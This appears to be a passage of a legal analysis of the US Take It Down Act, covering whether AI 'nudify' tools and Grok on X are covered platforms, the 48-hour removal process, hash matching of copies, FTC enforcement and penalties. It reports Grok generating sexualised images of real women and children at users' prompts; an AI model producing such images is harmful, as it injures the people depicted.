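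For a tool that stores nothing, the case therefore depends on "make available". Miers thinks generative AI tools "likely fall within the scope of the law", and that a system which generates and displays intimate images at a user's direction could have removal duties. A site that lets a customer download a fake nude has made it available to somebody, and Congress didn't add "to the public". The FTC goes slightly further in its guidance for businesses by replacing "make available" with "furnishes". A company that supplies pictures to order certainly furnishes them, but a court doesn't have to accept the agency's paraphrase.

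There are also good arguments for a narrower reading. Courts often interpret a word in a list by its neighbours, and publishing, curating and hosting all suggest a place where content is kept or shown. Under this reading, "make available" would still add something to the list, because it could cover links to images on other sites, for instance, as Miers also suggests.

The wording of the removal duties also supports the narrower reading. Section 3 requires a process for reporting an image "published on the covered platform" without the person's consent. If giving pictures privately to customers made a site a covered platform, the site would need a process for reporting published images even though it publishes none. The House committee described the duties as applying to "entities where NCII is found", which fits poorly with a tool whose pictures exist only on its customers' phones.

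The FTC could reply that the duty to have a removal process depends on the kind of service, not on the images it currently holds. A public knitting forum must have one even if nobody has ever posted a nude there. This is a fair answer, but users could still post a nude on the forum, while a tool with no shared pages gives them nowhere to post one.

The House committee's report is also an imperfect guide to the Act. It says the bill makes the "creation and publication" of NCII a federal crime, although the Act punishes only publishing and threats to publish. An FTC lawyer could quote that phrase to show that Congress was worried about the making of images, but a court would be right to give it little weight against the Act's text.

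The law firms' notes on the Act don't settle the dispute. Reed Smith places sites that "routinely host" NCII clearly within scope. The analysis on Mondaq describes the NCII-business test as covering those who regularly facilitate the "distribution" of NCII, which would exclude a tool that only creates it. In Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*, Covington lawyers summarise the same test using only the words "makes available" and say the requirements appear to apply broadly.

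These notes also lean towards caution because they are meant as practical advice. Reed Smith tells clients that the lowest-risk course is to set up a removal process if there is a reasonable argument that the law covers them. That is sensible advice for a business with something to lose, but it doesn't predict how a judge would rule. Miers reads the Act broadly in order to warn against it. The FTC and a fierce critic of the Act therefore largely agree about its reach, while the nudify companies, which have the strongest reason to argue for a narrow reading, have said nothing in public.

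### Whether a business that never asks about consent deals in nonconsensual images

The Act defines consent as "an affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" by an individual, free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. Consent must be affirmative and come from the person in the photo, so neither that person's silence nor a box ticked by the uploader is enough. Half of the sites in the Gibson study had consent clauses in their terms of service, but those clauses don't show that the people pictured consented.

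But a site that never asks about consent hasn't necessarily handled nonconsensual images. Some customers may upload photos of themselves, or of a partner who agreed. Neither the company nor the FTC can tell from a picture alone whether the person in it consented, and nobody seems to have measured how often customers have consent. The FTC would need evidence that the site regularly handles nonconsensual images.

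A dedicated nudify site should meet the NCII-business test without much difficulty. ISD found an offer to undress "any woman", which is not aimed at people who have obtained permission. The test also doesn't require the company to know that a particular image is nonconsensual, so an operator gains little by not asking. The criminal offence, by contrast, covers only someone who "knowingly" publishes.

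A nudify company could still argue that "nonconsensual" means without consent to publication. Section 3 refers to images published without consent, and a removal request must include information that helps the platform determine this. If the word means the same thing in the definition of a covered platform, a fake nude that only the customer has seen would fall outside that definition, even if the woman never agreed to its creation.

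The FTC could answer that the definition uses the word "nonconsensual" without mentioning publication, and that a woman who never authorised the picture can't have consented to anyone's use of it. Neither reading is absurd, and as with "make available", the outcome depends on whether the court thinks Congress was regulating only the spread of these images or also the trade in making them.

### Six kinds of service

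The table applies the two tests to different designs, assuming that the pictures show real, identifiable people nude without their consent. Its conclusions are judgements about the text, and the FTC might disagree with some.

| Service | Forum test | NCII-business test |
|---|---|---|
| Generator that shows the result only to the uploader | Fails | Uncertain |
| Generator that stores results on its servers | Probably fails | Probably passes |
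| Generator with a public gallery | Passes if sharing users' pictures is its main purpose | Passes |
| Undressing bot in a messaging app | The bot probably fails, but the messaging app probably passes | Uncertain for a bot in private chats |
| Face-swap app with a hidden undressing function | Fails unless it is mainly a place to share content | Depends on what it does with the pictures and how regularly |
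| General chatbot tied to a social network | The network passes, but the chatbot's own app probably fails | Uncertain for the chatbot's own app |

The purely private generator probably has the best defence, because once it has delivered and deleted a picture, there is nothing left on its site to take down. The danger to the woman comes from what the customer does next. If he posts the picture on a social network, that network must remove it, which is roughly how the Act was meant to work for the families in Aledo. A judge could still hold that selling fake nudes to order plainly makes them available, but that would stretch a law about removing published images.

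Small design changes weaken the defence. If the site keeps a history of results in each user's account, the FTC can argue that it hosts them. If it gives each result a link that anyone can open, it comes close to publishing them. FTC staff might find some of these details by testing the service, but they would probably need the company's records to learn how it stores and deletes results.

Of the designs in the table, a tool with a public gallery is most clearly a covered platform itself. The site displays the pictures to anyone who visits, so it publishes and hosts them on any reading. It doesn't matter whether users post the pictures or the operator picks them, because the exclusion for preselected content doesn't apply to a business that regularly deals in NCII. A site that advertises with sample nudes of identifiable women who didn't agree to them could be in the same position, even if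 it keeps its customers' results private.

With a messaging bot, there are two services to consider. A user sends the bot a photo in a chat and gets a fake nude back. The bot is an online service with the same problems as a private generator, unless it works in a group chat where others can see the result. The app that carries the chat is a separate service, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers it:

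- Lewis Rice's *New Federal Take It Down Act Gives Victims an Avenue*, a law firm's summary, says the Act leaves out private forums and encrypted peer-to-peer networks, and gives the messaging app Signal as an example.
- ZwillGen's *Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery on Your Platform?* (2025), from another firm, says there is no exception for end-to-end encrypted platforms, meaning those that can't read their users' messages.
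- The Center for Democracy & Technology made a similar point before the bill passed. In a joint letter, CDT (2025) called it "an existential threat to encrypted platforms" and noted that it excluded email.

The statute's text supports ZwillGen's reading. Congress listed "messages" among the kinds of user-generated content, and it excluded email but not other private messages. The FTC also names messaging platforms in its guidance. Lewis Rice's reading would require a court to hold that a private chat isn't a "forum" or that an app anyone can download doesn't serve the public. The first argument is at least reasonable. If the messaging app is a covered platform, a woman could ask it to remove a fake nude of her that the bot had posted in a group, although an encrypted service may be unable to find the image.

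The face-swap app raises the question of what "regular" means. Suppose the app store listing offers to put the user's face on a film star, and an extra menu, which the company advertises elsewhere, undresses the person in the photo. Showing that 95% of customers want the film-star feature wouldn't exempt the company, because the NCII-business test doesn't require NCII to be the main business. A separate price for undressing, or steady advertising of it, would be strong evidence of regular trade. As with any other generator, the FTC would still have to show that the app hosts the results or makes them available within the meaning of the Act.

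If an ordinary photo editor doesn't offer undressing and users make fake nudes by getting around its weak safeguards, its maker can argue that the images are an abuse of its business and not part of it. That defence would be less persuasive if the company learned that thousands of people were doing this every week and left the function running. The Act doesn't specify how much misuse amounts to a regular course of business.

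### Grok on X

Grok shows why the chatbot and the social network need to be assessed separately as covered platforms. Prism's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* reports that on 29 December 2025 Musk launched a photo-editing feature that let X users prompt Grok to change a picture, and Grok then posted the result on X. The same exchange created the image and made it public, so users didn't have to visit a nudify site or share the picture themselves.

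Users began to undress women with Grok at great speed, in what Reuters called a "mass digital undressing spree" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*). *How Elon Musk Turned Grok Into a Pedo Chatbot* (Silverman, 2026) cites one researcher's figure of more than 6,600 sexualised images an hour. At that rate, Grok would have matched the 428,000 requests that ISD counted over five months in less than three days. The hourly figure probably reflects a peak or a wider definition, so it is a poor basis for a total.

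The UK threatened to ban X and Grok, according to Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026), and Lawfare describes strong reactions in Indonesia and Malaysia. X said it had zero tolerance for nonconsensual nudity. The New York Times (2026) reported that after xAI introduced restrictions in January, Grok largely ignored requests on X to put women in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

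X is a covered platform because it is mainly a forum for user content. That test applies to X as a whole, so X is covered whether or not Grok's replies are user-generated, and Section 3 applies to any qualifying image published there. Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* pointed out in 2025 that Grok's replies are posted by X's own bot, not by another user. The distinction could matter a great deal in a lawsuit over who is responsible for the harm, but a woman doesn't need to resolve it to request an image's removal.

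She couldn't have used Section 3 in January, however, because it did not yet bind platforms. Ms. Magazine reported that requests to take down sexually explicit images made by Grok had apparently gone unanswered, but the FTC can't use Section 3 to penalise X for ignoring those requests at the time. X would now have to act on a valid request.

Even now, many of the Grok pictures would fall outside the Act. Lawyers and congressional staff told CyberScoop that it would clearly cover nudes and sexualised depictions of minors, but would be harder to apply to other images, such as a woman in a bikini. The New York Times also found pictures of women "drenched with fluids". The legal definition includes sexual fluids, so whether the Act covers these pictures could depend on what the liquid appears to be.

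Grok's own app and website are much more like the private generator. A chatbot mainly answers its users and doesn't let them post for one another, so it probably fails the forum test. Under the NCII-business test, the FTC would have to show that supplying nonconsensual nudes was a regular part of the service. xAI could cite X's stated policy against them, and the FTC could respond with evidence of what the tool produced.

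Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, called the companies' own liability "uncharted territory" in The Verge's *Grok is undressing children*. She was talking about AI-altered images of real children, but the description fits this question too. The FTC's list of 15 platforms doesn't resolve it. In May the agency reminded X of its duties under the Act, but the list doesn't include xAI or Grok.

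## What the removal process requires and whom it helps

Section 3(a) of the Act requires a covered platform to set up and explain a removal process, but the platform has no other duty under that section until someone asks it to remove an image. The Act therefore works best for people who know that an image of them exists and where to find it, and many victims of nudify tools don't know either.

### From the request to the removal

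The process must let an "identifiable individual" report an intimate image published on the platform without her consent and request its removal. Congress defined the term as a person who appears at least partly in the image and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature, such as a unique birthmark, is shown with it. A nudified photo normally keeps the victim's real face, so she should qualify even though an AI model generated the body.

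A representative can file the request if the person depicted has authorised it. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's note, gives the parent or guardian of a minor as an example. The Act doesn't specify what proof of authority a representative must provide.

The request must be in writing and contain four things:

- a physical or electronic signature from the person shown or her representative
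- an identification of the image, with enough information for the platform to find it
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that helps the platform determine this
- contact details for her or her representative.

To request removal, a victim doesn't have to know who made the image, which tool they used or who posted it. She also doesn't need a lawyer, a police report or a court order.

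The Act requires platforms to remove an image "as soon as possible", and no later than 48 hours after receiving a valid request. A request without a signature may not start the 48 hours. The FTC tells victims who have an account to look for a reporting option on or near the image, often behind three dots. On some platforms that option may lead only to an ordinary complaint about a breach of the platform's rules, with no place for a signature or a statement about consent. The platform could then argue that it never received a valid request. The FTC would have a good reply if the platform offered no other form, since the platform has to provide a process that works. But a victim is safer with a form that mentions the Act by name, such as those Indicator found on X, Tumblr and YouTube.

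Platforms must also explain the process in a clear and conspicuous plain-language notice, which can be a link to another page. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found some way to report fake intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store. It found no link that a person without an account could use on five of the 16, although two of those five said they would offer one from 19 May. On Bluesky, a user had to choose "Adult content" before an option for deepfakes appeared. Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the platforms' own free forms down the search results.

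The last part of Section 3(a) protects platforms from liability for removing an image in good faith, based on facts or circumstances that make unlawful publication "apparent", even if the image turns out to be lawful. A platform that took down a picture of a fully clothed politician might therefore have trouble relying on this protection. The Act does not similarly protect a platform that honestly but wrongly decides to leave an image up.

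### Whether fakes have to come down too

The removal process helps victims of nudify tools only if Section 3 covers AI-made images. The Congressional Research Service left that question open, but the broad reading, which treats a digital forgery as one type of intimate visual depiction, is more convincing.

The narrow reading, which limits the removal duty to real images, has some support outside the Act. The Act takes its definition of an intimate visual depiction from a 2022 law, and it is unsettled whether that law covers digitally altered images. Some members of Congress have introduced bills to add AI-made images to the 2022 law or to create a parallel right to sue, which suggests they weren't sure the law already covered those images.

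The definitions in Section 4 of the Act are weak evidence for either reading. They apply to the whole Act and include "digital forgery", which might suggest that Section 3 needs the term. But they also include "minor", and Section 3 uses neither term. The list looks like it was copied from the criminal part of the Act.

The FTC takes the broad view that NCII includes AI-made images, without arguing for it. It states this view in a footnote to its warning letter to the nudify companies, citing only its own advice page for consumers. A court would want a better reason, and would have to find it in the Act's definitions.

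The broad reading would also help victims when an image is visibly fake. A digital forgery must be realistic enough that a reasonable person couldn't tell it from an authentic image, but Section 3 has no such condition. If "intimate visual depiction" covers fakes by itself, a platform can't refuse a request just because the picture has a distorted hand or a nudify site's watermark. However, the same reading could also cover crude satire that nobody would mistake for a photograph. Miers points out that the Act has no express exception for parody or protest images that involve nudity.

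### What the FTC advises beyond the Act

The FTC's guide for businesses mixes the Act's requirements with suggestions of its own. The table separates them.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What the FTC adds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A clear, plain explanation, which can sit behind a link | Possibly a notice on the home page and wherever intimate content might appear |
| Making a request | A process open to the person shown or a representative | A request option on the photo or video itself, and an easy route for people without an account |
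| Tracking | Nothing | An identifying number for each request, and an explanation if the platform refuses it |
| Copies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies within 48 hours | Technology to stop removed images from reappearing, and sharing of hashes with other platforms |

The FTC states some of these points more firmly to victims than to businesses. It asks businesses to "consider" how people without an account could make a request, but on its page for victims it tells people to report any platform that requires them to open an account first. The Act doesn't mention accounts, but the agency has a reasonable argument, since the right to make a request belongs to the person in the picture, who may never have used the platform.

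Giving each removal request an identifying number would help both victims and platforms. Without one, a victim who complains to the FTC may struggle to show when the 48 hours began. The FTC (2026) said in its 19 May post for businesses that platforms should be ready to demonstrate compliance, and numbered requests with status updates would give them the evidence.

### How software recognises a copy

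Platforms use hashes to look for copies of an image. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and the same file always produces the same code. A platform can keep the hashes of images it has removed and compare the hash of each new upload with them, without keeping the images.

Platforms can find exact copies of an image with a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the file. False matches are practically impossible, but the method is easy to defeat because changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. It misses a copy if someone crops the picture or an app compresses it again while sending it.

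A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks. In one of the simplest versions, software shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and works out their average brightness. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, which gives a code of 64 digits. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions where their codes differ. A compressed copy might differ from the original in two or three positions, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32. The platform chooses a cut-off, such as six, and treats anything below it as a likely copy. A higher cut-off catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures that look similar.

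The Act doesn't specify which method a platform should use to find copies, and Orrick notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. The word "identical" is also a problem because, read strictly, it covers only files that match exactly, so a platform could ignore a repost with a slightly different crop. Many services also compress pictures when users upload them, so two posts that look the same may be different files. Exact matching alone would miss many of these copies, so Orrick advises clients to ask whether their tools, including perceptual hashing, are good enough.

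The word "known" adds to the uncertainty because it could limit the duty to copies that the platform already knows about. But the Act also requires platforms to "identify" copies, and that narrow reading would leave them little to identify, so they probably have to do some searching. The FTC tells platforms to "find and remove" duplicates and tells victims that they needn't report duplicates separately. Miers objects that this amounts to a "soft monitoring mandate", because a platform can find copies only by scanning what its users have posted.

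It is also unclear what happens if someone uploads the same image again a week later. The Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image and its copies but contains no express duty to block later uploads. The FTC only asks platforms to consider blocking them. Some already do. Cindy Southworth of Meta told Indicator that the company uses hashes to remove copies of known adult NCII and to prevent new ones. On a platform that doesn't block repeat uploads, the victim may have to file a new request each time.

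Services can also share hashes with multiple platforms. Adults can use StopNCII.org, a free service run by the Revenge Porn Helpline, a nonprofit. The FTC explains that the user selects the image on her own device, and the service creates a hash, or "digital fingerprint," and shares only that with participating platforms. For images of minors, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs a similar service called Take It Down, which is separate from the Act despite the name.

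These services can act before an image appears on a participating platform, while Section 3 applies only afterwards. But the victim needs a copy of the image to create the fingerprint. Someone who sent a real picture to a boyfriend probably still has it, but a girl whose classmate made a fake of her may never have seen the file.

### A worked example

Suppose a classmate copies a 15-year-old girl's photo from her public profile and runs it through a nudify tool twice. He keeps one result on his phone and posts the other on a social network. On Monday evening, a friend sends the girl a link to the post.

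The social network is a covered platform, so her position there is fairly strong. She or her father can fill in the form, sign it with a typed name if the platform accepts that, paste the link, and write that the picture is a fake nude of her and that she never agreed to its publication. If the network receives the form at 9 p.m. on Monday, it must remove the post by 9 p.m. on Wednesday. If three other pupils have reposted the same file, the network must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove their posts, without a separate request for each. If one of them wrote an insult across the picture before reposting it, the network could argue that this copy isn't identical, so she should report it separately.

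Nobody has published the picture on his phone, so the network has nothing to remove. If he posts it on Thursday, she needs to file a new request, which starts a new 48-hour period. The two pictures came from the same photo, but the model generated a new body each time, so the pixels differ and an exact hash won't connect them. A perceptual hash might, if her face, her pose and the background are much the same in both. The network could then send the new picture to a moderator, but the Act doesn't require this because the new picture isn't an identical copy.

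This is a serious weakness in a removal system for AI-made images. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* (2026) warns that victims may be unable to keep up with software that quickly produces many distinct pictures, because the burden of reporting falls on them. At the average lowest price in the 2024 study of nudify sites, ten more pictures would cost the classmate about $3, and the girl would have to find and identify all ten.

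She can demand much less from the nudify site, even if a court decides that the site is a covered platform. She first has to know which site he used, and the picture may not show that. She then has to provide enough information for the site to find an image she has never seen, in an account she can't open. She could send her original photo and the boy's name and ask the site to search for matches. That might be enough if the site stores uploads and results under real names or email addresses, but a site that keeps no such records couldn't find anything. The site could also reply that it never published the picture, or that it has already deleted it.

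Even a cooperative site couldn't solve most of her problem. Section 3 binds platforms, not individuals, so she can't use it to get the copy on the boy's phone deleted. It doesn't require the site to refuse her photo if someone uploads it again. She also can't use it to get the original photo taken down from other accounts, because a picture of a clothed girl isn't an intimate visual depiction. Miers suggests that AI providers could in theory remove stored outputs or retrain a model to exclude certain images. Retraining wouldn't help here, because the tool works from whatever photo the user uploads and doesn't need to have been trained on images of her.

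So if the site had added a removal form after receiving one of the FTC's warning letters, the form would barely have helped this girl. It would be much more useful to a woman whose fake appears in a site's public gallery, where she can find it and copy the link.

If the social network ignores her request, she can complain to the FTC after 48 hours. According to the FTC, a parent can also complain for her, as can anyone else with her permission. The complaint doesn't oblige the network to act by a particular date. Getting the picture removed is even harder if the boy shares it in a private group. Indicator points out that many fake nudes circulate in such groups through disappearing messages, which the victim can't see. She may know from friends that the picture exists but be unable to tell the platform where it is.

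### The risk of false requests

The main objection to this process, which Miers makes most fully, is that it makes lawful material too easy to remove. She compares it with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that lets copyright owners ask platforms to take down infringing copies. The DMCA requires part of a request to be made under penalty of perjury, and it gives the person who posted the material a way to object and have it restored. Section 3 of the Take It Down Act has neither safeguard, and a person who makes a false request faces no penalty under the Act, even for impersonating someone else.

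Miers also thinks the standard for identifying an image is dangerously loose. She asks whether a request about "nudes of me from college" would trigger the duty. On a large network it probably wouldn't, because the Act requires enough information to locate the image and that description would fit many posts. But a cautious platform might start searching anyway. Orrick advises collecting links, post numbers and usernames on the request form, which would avoid much of this trouble.

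Consent is the harder problem. Suppose an adult performer sells her own nude photos online, and a hostile stranger asks the platform in her name to remove one. The photo is obviously intimate, but it doesn't show whether she agreed to its publication. The platform has two days to find out who sent the request. Removing the photo is the safer choice, as Branum also argued in CyberScoop, because the platform risks a civil penalty if it wrongly leaves the photo up and has legal protection if it removes it in good faith.

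Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, expects the same result and worries most about sex workers, trans people and political speech. President Trump gave critics an example in 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody gets treated worse online. According to Miers, some people took this as a reference to an AI-generated video of Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet. Feet are not among the body parts the Act lists, so a platform could lawfully refuse to remove that video, but critics fear it would remove the video without checking.

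### The case for a fast process

Supporters of the Act can answer that platforms left to their own rules often did nothing. The best evidence comes from a 2024 audit of X. The researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images of fictional people, according to Techopedia, a technology website. They reported 25 as copyright violations and the other 25 under X's policy on nonconsensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in three weeks.

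*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), a University of Michigan article, presents the result as evidence that legal pressure matters. The university's researchers took part in the audit. The conclusion seems right, although the audit covered one platform and a small number of images, and took place before Section 3 applied. X could remove a picture within about a day when copyright law was involved, so it had the technical means. But the result also gives critics some support, because X complied with every copyright report, and they expect platforms to comply with removal requests whether or not the requests are honest.

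Speed also matters more for an intimate image than for most disputed posts. A fake nude that stays up for a month may end up on hundreds of phones, whereas a platform can restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake. Techdirt, which is otherwise very critical of the Act, accepts that removal could ease one harm victims describe, the fear that the image will appear whenever an employer or a new partner searches for their name.

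The Act doesn't prevent a platform from checking requests or hearing appeals. The FTC advises platforms to explain refusals, which implies that they will sometimes refuse, and Orrick recommends telling both the requester and the poster about the platform's decision. A platform can also restore an image after a successful appeal. But these steps are voluntary and cost more than removing every reported image.

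The critics are right about the missing safeguards. Congress could add a penalty for knowingly false requests and a right to appeal after removal without delaying help for honest victims. Their objection is much weaker for a dedicated nudify site, because the public would probably lose little valuable speech if such a site removed every reported picture.

### What the first months' figures can show

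There are still no good figures on how the process works. Neither the FTC nor the large platforms seem to have published counts of removal requests, refusals or removal times under the Act, and the FTC doesn't appear to have said how many complaints its website has received. Indicator's check in May recorded whether forms existed but did not test what happened after someone submitted one.

The Act doesn't require platforms to publish anything. Many already issue transparency reports once or twice a year, with figures on copyright claims and other removals. On 19 May, Techdirt asked them to include removal requests made under the Act by the end of 2026. It wanted each platform to report how many notices it received, what share it rejected, how long removal took and how many images it later restored. Techdirt also asked for the names of companies that file requests for other people, since it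 expects that business to grow.

If a platform removed 99% of reported images, that could mean that nearly all the requests were honest or that nobody checked them. The number of restored images would help show which was true, but only on platforms that let users appeal. Removal times would be more directly useful to victims, although Techdirt doubts that any platform would publish an average longer than 48 hours. Reports for the first half of 2026 could cover only the six weeks after the deadline, so the first figures for a full half-year would normally appear in 2027.

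## What the FTC would have to prove in court

If one of the 12 companies ignored its warning letter and still had no removal process, the FTC would have to prove three things in federal court to win a civil penalty: that the company runs a covered platform, that it failed to "reasonably comply" with the removal duties, and that it knew or should have known that the law prohibited its conduct. Because this would be a civil case, the FTC would only need to show that each point is more likely true than not.

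It is disputed whether nudify companies count as covered platforms, especially if their tools show each picture only to the customer who ordered it. A company that won on this point would defeat the whole case under Section 3, and the FTC would have to rely on its older power to stop unfair business practices.

### Proving that the company did not comply

Congress made it a violation to fail to "reasonably comply", which leaves some room for honest mistakes. A social network that took 50 hours to remove an image because the link in the request was broken might escape liability. A site with no removal process has made no attempt to comply, and dated screenshots of its pages could be enough to prove that.

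The company would have a weak defense if it argued that victims could always have written to the email address on its contact page. The Act also requires a notice that explains the process, and an email address alone does not meet that requirement.

It would be harder to prove that a company ignores requests sent through its removal form. FTC staff can't test the form with a made-up request, because a valid request must concern an existing image and come from the person shown or her representative. They would need a victim who had kept a copy of her request and could show that the image was still up two days later. The FTC invited reports of this kind in September.

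### What the company knew

The knowledge requirement comes from Section 5(m)(1)(A) of the FTC Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It applies to civil penalties for breaking an FTC rule, and the Take It Down Act treats a breach of its Section 3 as a breach of such a rule.

Under that provision, the company must have had "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. An operator knows whether its site has a removal form, but the FTC would have to show that the operator also knew, or had good reason to know, that the law required one.

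The warning letter would help the FTC prove knowledge, as long as it could show that the company had read the letter. Any reply would prove that, even one that only disagreed. If the company never replied, the FTC could still argue that knowledge was "fairly implied", because the law was public and the press had covered the deadline. The FTC could use the same argument to seek penalties from companies that never got a letter, although its evidence would be weaker.

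Millar and Marshall's *FTC Resurrects Penalty Offense Authority as Possible Civil Penalty Vehicle* describes a more formal way for the FTC to put companies on notice. Under a neighbouring provision, the FTC can seek penalties for a practice that it has already found unlawful in a case against someone else. That route requires actual knowledge, so the agency first sends companies a "Notice of Penalty Offenses". The May letters were not such notices and did not need to be, because implied knowledge is enough when a company breaks a rule.

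The company's best defense would be that it had read the law and honestly believed it wasn't covered. The letter supports this argument a little, because staff wrote that they had made no formal determination, and they didn't say which part of the definition the company met. Under the statute, it matters whether the company knew that the rule prohibited its conduct, so a reasonable mistake about the rule's reach seems relevant. But the test is partly objective, so a belief that no sensible reader of the Act would share wouldn't help. The argument would be somewhat credible from a private generator, but not from a site with a public gallery of fake nudes. Once a court had held that such tools are covered, the argument would be much weaker for any company.

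### Who would bring the case

The Justice Department gets the first chance to bring civil penalty cases. Under Section 56 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code (2022), the FTC has to notify the Attorney General before seeking a penalty, and the Attorney General then has 45 days to take the case. If the department doesn't act in that time, the FTC can sue in its own name.

The FTC doesn't need to wait for the Justice Department or prove what the company knew if it seeks a remedy other than a penalty. Its own lawyers can ask for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. They can also sue for redress for a rule violation under a provision (15 U.S.C. § 57b) that doesn't mention the company's knowledge.

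| What the FTC seeks | Proof of knowledge | Who sues | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Required | Justice Department, or the FTC if the department passes | Up to $53,088 per violation, paid to the government |
| Injunction | Not required | FTC | An end to the violation, for example by setting up a removal process |
| Redress for a broken rule | Not required | FTC | Refunds or damages for people the violation injured |

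An injunction looks more useful than a penalty if the aim is to stop a site quickly. Redress would be difficult in a case about a missing removal-request form, because the FTC would have to show what each woman lost by being unable to file a request. That loss is different from the harm caused by the picture itself, and probably smaller.

A penalty case would end some of the secrecy around the letters, because the FTC can settle one only if it publishes its reasons and a court approves the deal.

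### How large the penalty could be

The statute still prints a maximum of $10,000 per violation, but the government adjusts the figure for inflation, and the May letters put it at $53,088. For a continuing failure to comply with a rule, the U.S. Code counts each day as a separate violation. A missing removal process is about as clear an example of a continuing failure as one could find, so the ceiling for 30 days without one is:

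30 × $53,088 = $1,592,640

If a company still had no removal process on 5 December 2026, 200 days after the letters, the maximum penalty would rise to about $10.6 million. The FTC might try to double these sums, because the Act requires both a process and a notice explaining it, and a site with no removal page has neither. A judge could easily decide to count the two as a single violation.

These are maximums, and a court can set a much lower figure. It has to consider:

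- how culpable the company was
- whether it had done anything similar before
- its ability to pay
- the effect on its ability to stay in business
- "such other matters as justice may require".

When a court sets the penalty, a company that ignored a direct warning would do badly on culpability. It would probably do better on prior conduct, since nobody seems to have faced a Section 3 case before. A small operator's limited ability to pay could reduce the penalty a lot. At the average subscription of $16 a month that Gibson and colleagues recorded in 2024, a site would need almost 100,000 monthly payments to cover a penalty of $1.59 million. The court also considers the effect on the company's ability to stay in business. This factor normally protects a viable business from ruin, but a judge seems very unlikely to reduce a penalty to keep a nudify company open.

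The count becomes much less certain when a platform has a process but ignores requests. The Act doesn't specify whether to count requests or images. The duty arises when a platform receives a valid request, which suggests counting requests. But the platform must then remove "the intimate visual depiction", in the singular, which suggests counting images. Suppose three women each report five images, and the platform leaves all 15 up for 30 days after the 48-hour deadline.

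| Unit | Violations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Each request, once | 3 | $159,264 |
| Each image, once | 15 | $796,320 |
| Each request, every day | 90 | $4,777,920 |
| Each image, every day | 450 | $23,889,600 |

The highest figure is 150 times the lowest. The two daily counts seem to fit the statute better, because leaving an image up is a continuing failure, but no court appears to have chosen between them. The choice would matter most in settlement talks, where a platform has to guess how much it could lose. At trial, the judge could set a similar penalty under any of these maximums.

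The FTC might be unable to count violations by request or image against a company that never set up the removal process the Act requires. The 48-hour deadline starts when a platform receives a valid request through that process, so the company could argue that it never received one. A judge might refuse to let the company benefit from its own breach, but counting violations by day would be safer for the FTC.

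### The MyEx case

The FTC's second route is the general ban on unfair practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. *FTC v. EMP Media*, which Mufarrige cited in a footnote to the letter, shows how the agency has applied this test to intimate images.

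EMP Media, a Nevada company, started MyEx.com in about November 2011. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2018), the site invited visitors to "Add Your Ex" by submitting intimate pictures together with the person's name, age, location and, in earlier versions, phone number and social media profiles. It held about 12,620 entries by December 2017. For a time, its contact page told adults who wanted their entries removed "tough luck". At other times, victims received demands for $499 to $2,800, in some cases as an annual fee. EMP took in more than $4 million between January 2014 and April 2016.

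The FTC and Nevada sued in January 2018. The FTC alleged two unfair practices: soliciting intimate images and personal information and publishing them without consent, and charging people for removal. Nevada also claimed that the fees amounted to coercion under state law. To show substantial injury, the FTC quoted complaints from people who had lost work, received threats from strangers or needed treatment for depression. A trainee teacher feared that her career would end if even one pupil searched for her online.

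At least one of the pictures was fake. A mother told the FTC that the site had posted a picture of a naked woman with her daughter's face edited onto it, and that she had to pay about $500 to get it removed. The FTC quoted her complaint along with the others and did not distinguish between real and fake images.

The company and one of its officers, Shad Applegate, did not contest the case. In June 2018, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada ordered them to pay $2,022,930 (*Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment and Final Order for Permanent Injunction*, 2018). It banned them from publishing anyone's intimate images without notice and written consent and from charging removal fees, and gave them 30 days to destroy the images they held. According to the FTC, the site had gone offline shortly after the lawsuit began. Another officer, Aniello Infante, had already settled. FindLaw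 reported that he would pay only $15,000 of a judgment of more than $200,000 because he could not afford the rest.

The case has limited value as a precedent because it ended in a default judgment. The court accepted the FTC's factual claims as true, and nobody argued that the FTC had stretched the meaning of "unfair". The judge did find that the complaint stated valid legal claims, which gives the case some weight, but he gave no reasoning for that finding.

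The FTC also couldn't get the money the same way today. It had sued under Section 13(b), and in 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that this section doesn't allow the agency to obtain money awards. The FTC can still seek injunctions under it.

### Could the ban on unfair practices reach the making of images?

Section 3 covers images only after someone has published them. The ban on unfair practices has no such limit, and the FTC keeps its other powers under the Take It Down Act. So the FTC could try to argue that selling fake nudes of women who never agreed to them is unfair, even if the site publishes nothing.

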